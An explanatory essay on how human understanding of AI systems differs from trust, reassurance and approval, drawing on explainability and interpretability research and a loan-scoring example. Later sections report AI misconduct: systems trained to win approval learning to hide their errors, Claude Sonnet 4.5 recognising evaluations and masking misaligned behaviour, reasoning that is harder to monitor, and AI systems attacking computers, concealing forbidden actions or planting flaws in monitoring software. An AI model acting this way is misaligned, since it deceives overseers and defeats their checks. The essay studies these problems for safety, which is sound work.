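# Telling Human Understanding of AI Systems Apart from Reassurance and Approval

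## What is the difference between understanding an AI system, trusting it and approving of it?

A person can understand an AI system, trust it or approve of it without doing the other two. Understanding a system means being able to say correctly what it would do in new or altered cases, and what in the system would cause it to do that. Trusting it means expecting it to do a particular job and accepting the risk that it will not. Approving of it means judging an answer, an action or the whole system favourably. Much of the confusion comes from two related states. One is the feeling of understanding, which is the sense that one understands, accurate or not, and the other is reassurance, which is a drop in worry, whatever its cause. Two relevant research fields are explainability, which develops methods that give people reasons for a system's outputs, and interpretability, which works out how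 a model computes those outputs, often by studying its internals.

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications from 0 to 100, refuses everyone who scores below 50, and sends a reason with each refusal. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires banks to give reasons, but Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, argue that stable and trustworthy reasons become harder to supply once a bank adopts AI. *See What I Mean?* (2025), which models how people take in explanations, contrasts "Loan denied because income is $5k below threshold" with "Model output reflects input patterns". An applicant could act on the first reason, but the second is true of every model and so gives no information about the one the bank used.

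### Why reading the code is not enough

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs (such as income, existing debt and years in a job) by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. Programmers write that arithmetic and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights over many passes through past loan records until the network's scores fit them. The code therefore doesn't contain the rule for refusing people, and the same code trained on other records would refuse different people. Nobody wrote the "blueprint" for how a network does its task, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts it, so researchers have to study networks roughly as physicists study the weather, by making observations, forming conjectures and trying to refute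 them.

The bank can look at the network's weights, but they are hard to interpret. Even a network with six inputs, two layers of twenty units and one output has 581 adjustable numbers, and the effect of each depends on the rest. Logistic regression, an older statistical method, is easier to interpret because in its basic form it has a single weight for each input, so anyone can see which way income pushes the result and how strongly. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) observe that decision makers can understand a model of that kind and justify it to shareholders and regulators, but can no longer do so with deep networks.

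### Understanding as an ability

Someone who understands the loan model can predict the score of an applicant they have not seen before. They can say how the score would differ if the applicant had earned $5,000 more and everything else were the same. They can also say which changes to the application or the model itself would alter the model's behaviour, such as removing postcode from the inputs or retraining on different records.

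People can often predict a model's decisions without understanding how it makes them. Suppose a loan model's score depends heavily on postcode, and people in the penalised postcodes mostly earn less. A loan officer who believes that the model refuses low earners will predict most of its decisions correctly, but will be wrong about a high earner from one of those postcodes. Testing predictions on altered cases like this distinguishes an understanding of the model from a belief that happens to match most of its decisions.

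Philosophers have reached a similar idea from another direction. The entry *Understanding* (2021) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of them, including Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld, who hold that people who understand something can do things that others cannot, such as apply it to new cases and draw new inferences. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate what a change in one part will do to the others. Alison Hills has a more exact list of six abilities, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets out. Translated to the loan model, a person who understands why it refused an applicant can:

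- follow somebody else's explanation of the refusal;
- explain it in their own words;
- infer the refusal from the postcode;
- infer a different outcome from a different postcode;
- supply the right reason on hearing of the refusal;
- supply the right different reason on hearing of a different outcome.

Reciting the bank's letter word for word demonstrates none of these. Strevens (2024) similarly argues in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* that having a correct explanation is not enough for understanding. One must also grasp it, which for Strevens roughly means being able to recognise instances of the properties it mentions.

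Some philosophers doubt that understanding requires special abilities. Emily Sullivan objects that ordinary knowledge takes abilities too, since a person knows that a traffic light is red only if they would also have got the colour right had it been different. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities in question "especially unspecial". Kunihisa Morita replies to Sullivan that the abilities needed to know a fact must already be there, whereas a person who comes to understand why something happens acquires new ones. Christoph Kelp raises a different objection, that an omniscient being who never bothered to infer anything would still seem to understand everything. These disputes about what understanding consists in matter less for finding out whether a loan officer understands a model, because both sides would expect an officer who does to get the what-if questions right.

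The older distinction between knowing that and knowing how fits the loan case. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms "comprehension" and "enabledness", each ranging from shallow to deep, and also gives the example of a loan refusal. The applicant first learns that the decision depends on income, loan amount and repayment term. By asking what-if questions on the bank's website, the applicant then finds that several small changes may do more than one large change, and becomes able to predict how a change in the inputs will affect the decision. On the paper's account, the evidence for this ability is how people cope with an unfamiliar situation, not whether they can recall facts.

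Understanding also comes in degrees, and a person can understand a system despite a few false beliefs about minor details. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) write that how much understanding is enough depends on who needs it, what they need to understand and why. The loan officer who uses the model needs to know what kinds of application it gets wrong. An auditor needs to know whether scores across thousands of applicants depend on anything the law forbids. A developer needs to know what in the weights or the training records causes that dependence and what would remove it, while an applicant may need to know only the one or two changes that would reverse the decision. Zhu and colleagues add, however, that what is true does not vary with the recipient's preferences, and that a satisfying explanation can still be false.

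Even an accurate explanation of a score can leave people with wrong beliefs about the model. In an experiment close to the bank's situation, reported in *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a small neural network with six inputs on home-equity credit records and showed lay people explanations of individual scores. The nine people they interviewed generally read the explanations correctly, but when a question went beyond what an explanation showed, they usually didn't notice and made an assumption instead. One saw that three features had lowered a score and concluded that the applicant should increase them, which does not follow. In an online study with 316 participants, the right answer to six of the ten comprehension questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants who had only the explanation answered 49.3% correctly when it showed how much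 each feature had contributed, and 40.1% when it showed how the score would change as one feature varied.

### Feeling, reassurance, trust and approval

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned in the 1960s that a scientifically worthless answer can still give the questioner a sense of having understood. De Regt later argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Researchers need to measure the feeling and the understanding separately, and some do. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) reports the share of six factual questions that participants answered correctly and, separately, their ratings of statements about their own understanding.

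Self-ratings alone are hard to interpret. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding AI-written explanations to charts raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust in 128 participants, with estimated effects of 0.35 and 0.26, both clearly above zero. Neither rating measures whether participants could have predicted an output. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a loan study, one participant praised explanations that "explain well the rationale behind accepting or rejecting the loan". The explanations may have done so, but the remark is evidence of how they felt to the participant. Asking that participant to predict the decision on the next application would provide better evidence of understanding.

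Reassurance is defined even more loosely, because it can have any cause. A loan applicant may worry less because they learned that the score ignores medical history, because the letter was polite, or because the loan was approved.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) argues that trust requires a risk that the person perceives, and that it always attaches to a "contract", a specific thing the system is supposed to do. A loan officer might trust a model to rank applicants by risk but not to treat postcodes fairly. Stated trust is what the officer says on a questionnaire, and reliance is what the officer does with the model's recommendations. The two can differ. An officer may rate the model three out of ten and still follow nearly all its recommendations because checking takes an hour.

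Trust is warranted when it exists because the system is reliable in the relevant way. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring their trust again. If the officers' trust doesn't change after the bank swaps in a broken model, something other than reliability was producing it, perhaps an attractive interface. Even trust in an excellent model can therefore be unwarranted. An officer who trusts it because of its interface will come to no harm, but would have trusted a bad model just as much.

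Warranted trust does not require understanding, either. A long record of correct decisions can warrant trust, provided those decisions were made in cases like the ones people now face. Most people trust their doctor in this way.

Approval is a judgment that involves values. Mueller and colleagues relay computer scientist Ed Felten's list of four problems that people have with algorithms: confidentiality, complexity, unreasonableness and injustice. Confidentiality and complexity keep people from understanding the loan model. But a critic who finds the model unreasonable or unjust may understand it fully, and better explanations will not change that critic's mind. Conversely, an applicant who got the loan may approve of the model while knowing nothing about it.

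Crossing understanding with reassurance gives four cases, all of which could arise at the same bank.

| | Reassured | Not reassured |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands the model** | A developer tests thousands of altered applications, learns to predict how the score responds to income and debt, finds nothing untoward and worries less. | An auditor changes only the postcode on a batch of applications, sees approvals turn into refusals, can now predict whom the model will turn down and why, and is alarmed. |
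| **Does not understand it** | An applicant reads a polite letter with a tidy reason and stops worrying, but could not say what would change the decision. | An applicant learns only that "model output reflects input patterns" and is as worried as before. |

The auditor became more worried as a result of understanding the model better. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues count this as a success, since they hold that one purpose of explanation is to increase distrust of systems that do not deserve trust. A bank that surveyed only people's worry would record the audit as a failure and the polite letter as a success. The applicant's calm would be reasonable if independent testers had checked the model thoroughly and the applicant knew it, but it would still not be understanding.

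### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the auditor is right about the postcodes, but the bank still gives income as the reason in its letters. Applicants find this explanation convincing because banks do care about income, which makes it plausible. But it is not faithful, because it does not correctly describe what produced the output. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If the score had dropped because of the last digit of the applicant's telephone number and the bank gave that as the reason, the explanation would be faithful, but most readers would assume it was a clerical error.

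Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge will act on it. People can't detect the problem by inspecting the explanation, since anyone who knew the model well enough to judge the explanation's faithfulness would not have needed it. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation loses something by simplifying, and they ask how faithful an explanation has to be for a given use.

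### Accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones

Reliance on a system can be observed, but frequent acceptance of its outputs is not necessarily a good sign. It is more informative to separate acceptance when right, the share of correct outputs that people accept, from acceptance when wrong, the share of incorrect outputs that they accept. Discrimination is the first rate minus the second.

Suppose three loan officers each review the same 100 of a model's recommendations, 80 of them correct and 20 wrong. An officer who overrules the model makes the opposite decision.

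| Officer | Accepts when right | Accepts when wrong | Total accepted | Discrimination | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 95 | 0 points | 77 |
| B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 76 | 70 points | 88 |
| C | 60 of 80 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 76 | −5 points | 64 |

A has the highest total acceptance, and B and C are tied. But B can tell the model's good recommendations from its bad ones, while C does so slightly worse than someone choosing blindly. B is also the only officer who makes more correct decisions than the 80 the model would have made alone. In general, if the model is right with probability *p*, total acceptance is *p* × (acceptance when right) + (1 − *p*) × (acceptance when wrong). An explanation that only made people more agreeable would raise both acceptance rates, and therefore the total, without changing discrimination.

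Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their account, trusting that a model is correct means being able to see the patterns that distinguish its correct cases from its incorrect ones. For example, a model might be right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed applicants, with equal numbers of each, so that it is right half the time overall. An officer who knows this accepts every recommendation about salaried applicants and reverses every one about self-employed applicants. The officer then accepts 90% of the model's correct recommendations and 10% of its incorrect ones, and makes the correct decision in 90 cases out of 100.

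Measuring any of this requires cases with known answers. Lending provides only some of them, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

High discrimination does not prove that a user understands the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights the words that supposedly drove its decision. It highlights random meaningful words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when the decision is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, even though the highlights describe nothing about how the system decides. A loan officer could achieve excellent discrimination just by learning to distrust decisions with highlighted commas, without knowing how the model uses an applicant's postcode.

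## Is explainability research meant to inform people or to win their trust?

Explainability researchers have stated both aims, often in the same paper. The aims are compatible when a system is right, since accurate information about a good decision gives people a reason to trust it. They conflict when the system is wrong, because an informative explanation would make people trust the decision less.

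### Trust as the declared aim

A 2016 funding programme from the defence agency DARPA shaped explainable AI into an organised field. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the programme made users' trust its central objective. Also in 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, a widely used explanation method. They started from the practical worry that people won't use a model they don't trust, and they distinguished trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a whole model enough to deploy it.

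LIME explains one prediction at a time and needs no access to the model's internals. For a model that sorts texts into categories, it works like this:

1. Delete random words from the text to make many altered copies.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its outputs.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum of a few words that imitates those outputs as closely as possible.
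5. Show the user the words and their weights.

LIME selects the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + Ω(*g*). *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the real model *f* on cases near the one being explained (*π* defines "near"), and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. Ω is included so that people can understand *g*, but neither term measures whether the explanation convinces them.

In the paper's best example, trust ought to fall. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were from the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers and would have failed on text from anywhere else.

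Elsewhere, though, Ribeiro and colleagues support the case for explanations with earlier findings that they increase people's acceptance of film recommendations. Higher acceptance is beneficial only if the recommendations were good. Surveys of the field also mix the two aims. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), written for the insurance industry, lists trust first among its criteria and describes it as being able to rely on a model "with complete peace of mind", which is reassurance. By contrast, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) reports that the most common reason for explainability in the papers it reviewed was to extract information about a model's inner relations.

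### Several goals under one word

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers promised trust without defining it. If trust is confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. If trust is a feeling of ease, an explanation could produce it even when the understanding served no other purpose. Trust might also mean being comfortable handing over control, in which case it matters which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. Putting a model in charge makes nothing worse if it errs only where people would too, but a model that fails on cases people find easy still needs a supervisor.

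Trust was one of five goals that Lipton found under the word "interpretability". The others were discovering causes, coping with changed conditions, giving decision-makers useful information, and checking that decisions are fair. According to Lipton, people ask for interpretability when a model's accuracy score leaves out something they care about. In one of Lipton's examples, a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as lower risk. Asthmatic patients did die less often in the hospital's records, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk. Tests on past records would not have revealed this problem, so someone needed to know what the model had learned, and reassurance would have done harm.

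Lipton also distinguished two ways researchers pursue these goals. One is transparency, where a person can follow how the model works. The other is explanation after the fact, which may be useful without revealing the mechanism. Human loan officers are "interpretable" only in this second sense, because they can give reasons for a refusal but nobody can trace the computation in their brains.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) tried to make interpretability measurable. They called a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it in terms people understand, and they saw interpretability largely as a way to check for other properties that are hard to test formally, including fairness, privacy, reliability and trust. Their taxonomy of evaluations included both studies of people using explanations in practical applications and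 quantitative scores that require no human participants. They hoped that results from many such evaluations would reveal common factors behind explanations that work.

### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

When researchers use human studies to judge explanations, people's preferences affect the scores. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) raised this problem within months of Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal. Herman calls an explanation method descriptive if it matches the underlying model as closely as its format (such as a decision tree of limited depth) allows. A persuasive method sacrifices some of this accuracy to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or way of thinking.

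Herman starts from the finding that people better understand and trust models that match their expectations. For example, loan officers might believe that income drives refusals when the model actually relies on postcode. If one explanation method reports postcode and another reports income, the officers may rate the second more highly because it matches their mistaken belief. If journals then publish the top-scoring methods and other researchers copy them, the field would drift over several years towards explanations that fit what people already thought. This can happen without anyone intending to mislead, and because the bias is spread across many small design choices, it is hard to tell how much accuracy the field has lost.

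As one remedy, Herman proposes that researchers work in two steps. They first build the most accurate explanation they can, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and check it against the model without involving users. They then simplify it, perhaps by cutting everything below level 10. Working in this order makes the loss of accuracy visible.

The other remedy is to include the user's expectations explicitly in the formula. Herman adds a penalty equal to *C* times the squared difference between the user's expectation and the explanation's prediction, where *C*, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly users trust their own judgment over the explanation. Suppose the model scores an applicant at 40 when the officer expected 60. If the explanation can show any score *y*, and its inaccuracy is also a squared difference, it will minimise (*y* − 40)² + *C*(*y* − 60)², which gives *y* = (40 +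 60*C*)/(1 + *C*). The explanation shows the model's actual score of 40 when *C* is 0, about 47 when *C* is 0.5, and 50 when *C* is 1. At a bank that refuses everyone below 50, that last change is the difference between refusal and approval. The formula therefore shows how much accuracy is lost to please the user. Herman concedes that it would be hard to apply, since someone would have to find out what each user expects, and any preference missing from the formula would still bias the results unnoticed.

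Herman offers no experiment. The argument is strong against studies that measure satisfaction or trust, but much weaker against a study in which officers predict the model's decisions on applications where their expectations and its behaviour differ, because flattering explanations would make them fail. Herman classes user trust and user understanding together as persuasive goals because both depend on human psychology. That seems to be a mistake, since tailoring an explanation to a reader can help the reader learn something true.

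### What happens when a system learns to convince

Herman's bias arises as researchers choose among methods. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, extend the worry to a system whose training directly rewards it for explanations that people find convincing. They were responding to work on software that explained itself in ordinary language, using after-the-fact rationalisations that did not always match how it had decided. Their rule is that explanations should serve to inform people, "never to appease or convince them".

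The reason for the rule is that when a system makes a decision and then explains it, training rewards the explanation if the person accepts the decision. An accurate explanation can earn the reward when the decision is right, because the facts support it. When the decision is wrong, an accurate explanation tends to expose the error and lose the reward, while an explanation that hides the error keeps it. Training therefore strengthens habits that hide errors, and Critch and Krueger conclude that it in effect teaches the system to deceive people whenever it is wrong.

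In a hypothetical example, a bank trains a language model to write reasons for loan recommendations and rewards it whenever an officer accepts a recommendation. Of 100 recommendations, 80 are right. With accurate reasons, officers accept 76 of the right ones and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so the model earns 80 rewards. With reasons that make every recommendation sound sensible, they accept 76 of the right ones and 19 of the wrong ones, so it earns 95. All 15 extra rewards come from wrong recommendations. Discrimination, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations, drops from 75 percentage points to zero.

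This can happen even if the system doesn't know that it is wrong and has no intention to deceive. A uniformly confident style is enough to cause it. But the argument does require that the system be rewarded only for convincing people. If the bank waited to see which borrowers repaid, and penalised reasons that had got bad loans approved, accurate reasons would regain some of their advantage. That correction only works if somebody eventually learns the truth, and Critch and Krueger, who write about the risk of human extinction, are thinking of systems whose worst mistakes people could not discover by trial and error. A convincing explanation could lead people to deploy a powerful system without recognising that its aims conflicted with theirs.

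They recommend finding out which features of explanations people instinctively prefer and which ones improve their judgment, rather than ignoring what people like. The two can overlap. Psychological research by Tania Lombrozo found that people favour simple explanations, which may not be true, but also favour explanations they can use for future predictions and interventions. The second preference is close to a preference for understanding.

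Researchers can also train a model to write explanations without using readers' judgments of them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe in words the numbers inside another copy at a given moment, and a third copy to reconstruct those numbers from the description alone. The describing model is rewarded when the reconstruction is close, so its descriptions have to carry information about the numbers, and it earns nothing just for sounding sensible. This removes the incentive that worries Critch and Krueger, but it doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the training explicitly pushes the descriptions to be faithful or even interpretable, and they checked their findings by other methods.

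### The case for aiming at trust

Trust can still be a legitimate aim. If officers ignore a model that makes better decisions than they do, applicants get worse decisions, and an explanation that persuaded the officers to use it would do some good. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues say warranted trust should rise and fall with a system's reliability, which allows for explanations that raise trust in a system that deserves it. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup example meets that standard, though it did not persuade anyone to use a system.

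Simplification is a harder problem, because an explanation has to leave things out for anyone to follow it. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and that people can't take in hundreds or thousands of contributing factors even when they can inspect each one. On similar grounds, Afroogh and colleagues object to explaining opaque models with simpler ones at all. They argue that if the simple model matched the original completely, the original would not have been opaque, so the simple model must be unfaithful or at best of unknown faithfulness. They propose that qualified experts instead verify a system's predictions and certify the system.

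The objection would also rule out street maps, which leave out nearly everything about a city and still get people to the station. A method should be judged by how it decides what to leave out. LIME drops the words that contribute least to imitating the model near the input being explained, and it can report how good the imitation is, so a user can learn when to discount the explanation. A method could also simplify by dropping whatever would trouble the reader, and its output might be just as short.

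*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) defends trust more radically, arguing that explanation will sometimes fail however good everyone's intentions are. It models explanation as a search. The explainer knows *N* concepts, of which the listener shares *K*, and the idea to be explained is not among the shared ones. The explainer tries one concept at a time and succeeds on reaching a shared one, which can then be connected to the new idea. Even when both parties are honest and motivated and communicate perfectly, the expected number of attempts is *N*/(*K* + 1). An explainer with 300 concepts needs about 27 attempts on average if 10 are shared, and 100 if only 2 are.

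Each attempt to find a shared concept takes time, and each failure is evidence that the parties share little. Suppose success is worth *B* and every amount of overlap seems equally likely at the start. The first attempt then has an expected benefit of *B*/2. If it fails, the expected benefit of the second is only about *B*/3 when *N* is large. If the time each attempt takes is worth 0.4*B*, a sensible pair will stop after one failure, even though a shared concept may well exist. Truong and colleagues give the example of an expert who explains a loan refusal in terms of feature scores and training mathematics and never mentions the familiar credit factors the applicant would have understood. They add that, for the same amount of overlap, the search takes longer the more a system knows, so the most valuable systems may be the hardest to explain.

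The model assumes that one shared concept is enough and that the listener will follow a bridge of any length, so real explanations should fail more often than it predicts. But it also assumes that the explainer has no idea what the listener knows. A teacher who has met many students does better than that, and a language model trained on many examples of what people find confusing might too.

Even if the result holds, it gives little support to explanations designed to win trust. Truong and colleagues regard trust as an inferior substitute for understanding, since people who merely accept a conclusion can't adapt it or apply it independently. They also warn that superficial explanations from a language model today may lead people to ask for fewer real ones later. They recommend that AI systems earn trust as calculators did, through a checkable record of right answers in a particular domain,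 which would leave explanations free to inform.

### What European law asks for

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to make high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring of individuals, transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. Article 86 gives people significantly and adversely affected by a decision the right to obtain from the organisation "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

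Both articles require information, and neither makes compliance depend on whether anyone feels reassured. Article 13 comes closer to requiring understanding, because an organisation can hardly use a score appropriately without some idea of when it goes wrong. But a refused applicant could receive everything Article 86 mentions and still not know what would have changed the outcome.

In 2016, when an earlier EU law on personal data had prompted talk of a "right to explanation", Lipton asked how anyone could prove such an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing". Lipton suggested that a useful explanation would have to make claims that could turn out false, and give people a way to contest them and get the decision changed. "Your income is $5,000 below our threshold" meets the first requirement, because an applicant can dispute the income with a payslip and an auditor can check whether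 the model applies such a threshold.

### From full reverse-engineering to useful tools

Interpretability researchers who study the insides of neural networks have mostly been their own audience, so they were less tempted to try to win the public's trust. They set out to understand the networks completely. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes at length a 2021 passage in which Elhage and colleagues compared the task to turning compiled software back into readable source code. They hoped this would explain existing safety problems and perhaps even anticipate those of models not yet built.

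Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites disappointing progress and the failure of most existing techniques on large models that reason at length and act in complex environments. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that stand in for the eventual goal.

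The team's account of its own detour resembles Herman's argument, applied to researchers instead of users. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can hopefully name. The researchers kept improving a score for how closely the parts reproduced the original activity, but couldn't say what a better score would let anyone do. They learned more from proxy tasks, which showed that the technique was good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept they already had in mind. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, one of the team's researchers, says that it is "really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research".

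A case from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, persuaded the team that partial understanding can be enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them as tests. Researchers measured the difference between the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested and on a contrasting prompt, then subtracted that difference from its activity during the tests. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The researchers' understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete, but it was enough to change the model's behaviour and give them a reason to trust the original result less.

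A team that pursues usefulness might lose sight of understanding. DeepMind's researchers reply that a proxy task can be a test of understanding. In one task they recommend, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it. Another task is to find the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively. People who can do that are predicting how a system would behave in a changed situation.

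Anthropic's own team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) says the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now prioritizes work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading what models write is becoming less reliable for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also points to incidents in which AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators need to establish what the model was "thinking", and the company needs to explain the causes to the public.

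Explaining an AI incident to the public also requires persuasion. Nanda imagines a lab catching a model as it plants a security hole in monitoring software. The model might have been confused, and nobody will respond properly unless researchers can make a rigorous case about what happened and why. There is nothing wrong with persuading people this way if they are convinced by the evidence. But a company that investigates its own model has an interest in a reassuring answer, which is a good reason to let outsiders repeat the analysis.

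Some researchers think the retreat from full understanding is premature. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model used in much of the early work, were easy to interpret. After ordinary design improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100% of them were. A neuron could seem easy to interpret only because a researcher feels they understand it, but testingthewaters reports that other work from Goodfire produced written explanations of neurons that help predict when they fire. Predicting when one neuron fires is still far from predicting what a whole model will do in an untested situation.

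## Why do people feel they understand when they do not?

People mostly judge whether they understand something by whether it feels clear, and rarely check. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that this feeling is especially misleading about how things work. They called the error the illusion of explanatory depth.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil had people rate their own understanding, try to use it, and rate it again. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure, participants did the following:

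1. They learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

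People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain what they knew. They had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms, such as zippers, more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) report no overestimate for procedures, so people can tell fairly well whether they know how to cook pasta.

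Rozenblit and Keil proposed four reasons why people overestimate their understanding, which *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises. All four apply easily to the bank's loan model. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. They also mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together, so an applicant who can list income, debt and postcode may feel able to explain how the model produces the score. Explanations have no obvious end point, so it is harder to tell whether you have fully explained something than whether you have named the capital of Peru. Finally, people seldom practise explaining complicated things, so they have few chances to discover that they can't.

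Everyday language may add to the confusion. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked how well they understand a device may instead answer the easier question of whether they can operate it. Someone who uses a chatbot daily could honestly rate their understanding as high because they know how to use it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may treat whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge.

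Explaining how something works exposes the illusion of understanding in a way that giving reasons does not. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* reports experiments in which people rated their understanding of a policy lower after explaining in detail how it would work, but not after listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Most AI explanations offered to users are lists of reasons, so a loan officer could repeat one without noticing that they don't understand how the system works.

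In three preregistered experiments reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), participants rated how well they understood six items, explained one, and then rated all six again. Their ratings also fell for the items they had not explained. Trying to explain a zipper made people less sure that they understood helicopters or, in the last experiment, how snow forms. The usual account of the illusion, in which people try to explain the zipper, discover what they don't know and lower their rating, therefore can't fully explain the results.

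Two of the experiments included a comparison group who copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything, and their ratings also fell. In the first, the average drop was 0.36 points for the item people had explained, 0.44 for the other items, and 0.19 for people who had only copied text. In the second, the drops were 0.21, 0.42 and 0.15. Some of the fall therefore comes from being asked twice, and some seems to be a general loss of confidence. Earlier researchers had usually found no drop in their comparison groups, so the details of the design may matter. A lower second rating also does not prove that the first was too high, because showing that requires testing what people can do.

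### What the feeling is worth

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that the feeling of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is correct. A good explanation describes the causes accurately, but Trout held that the feeling often comes from two well-documented biases, overconfidence and hindsight. Overconfidence makes people surer of their beliefs than their record justifies. Hindsight makes an outcome seem predictable once people know it, so a story that ends in that outcome feels right whether or not it is true. People are very prone to hindsight bias when they judge explanations of AI decisions. For example, a refused applicant already knows the decision when reading the bank's reason, and never has to find out whether that reason would have helped predict it.

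Training in science may not remove the problem. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) uses experiments by Keil and co-authors to argue that scientists may suffer from the illusion too. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes lay understanding as coarse and full of gaps, and notes recent views that formal scientists' understanding is not so different.

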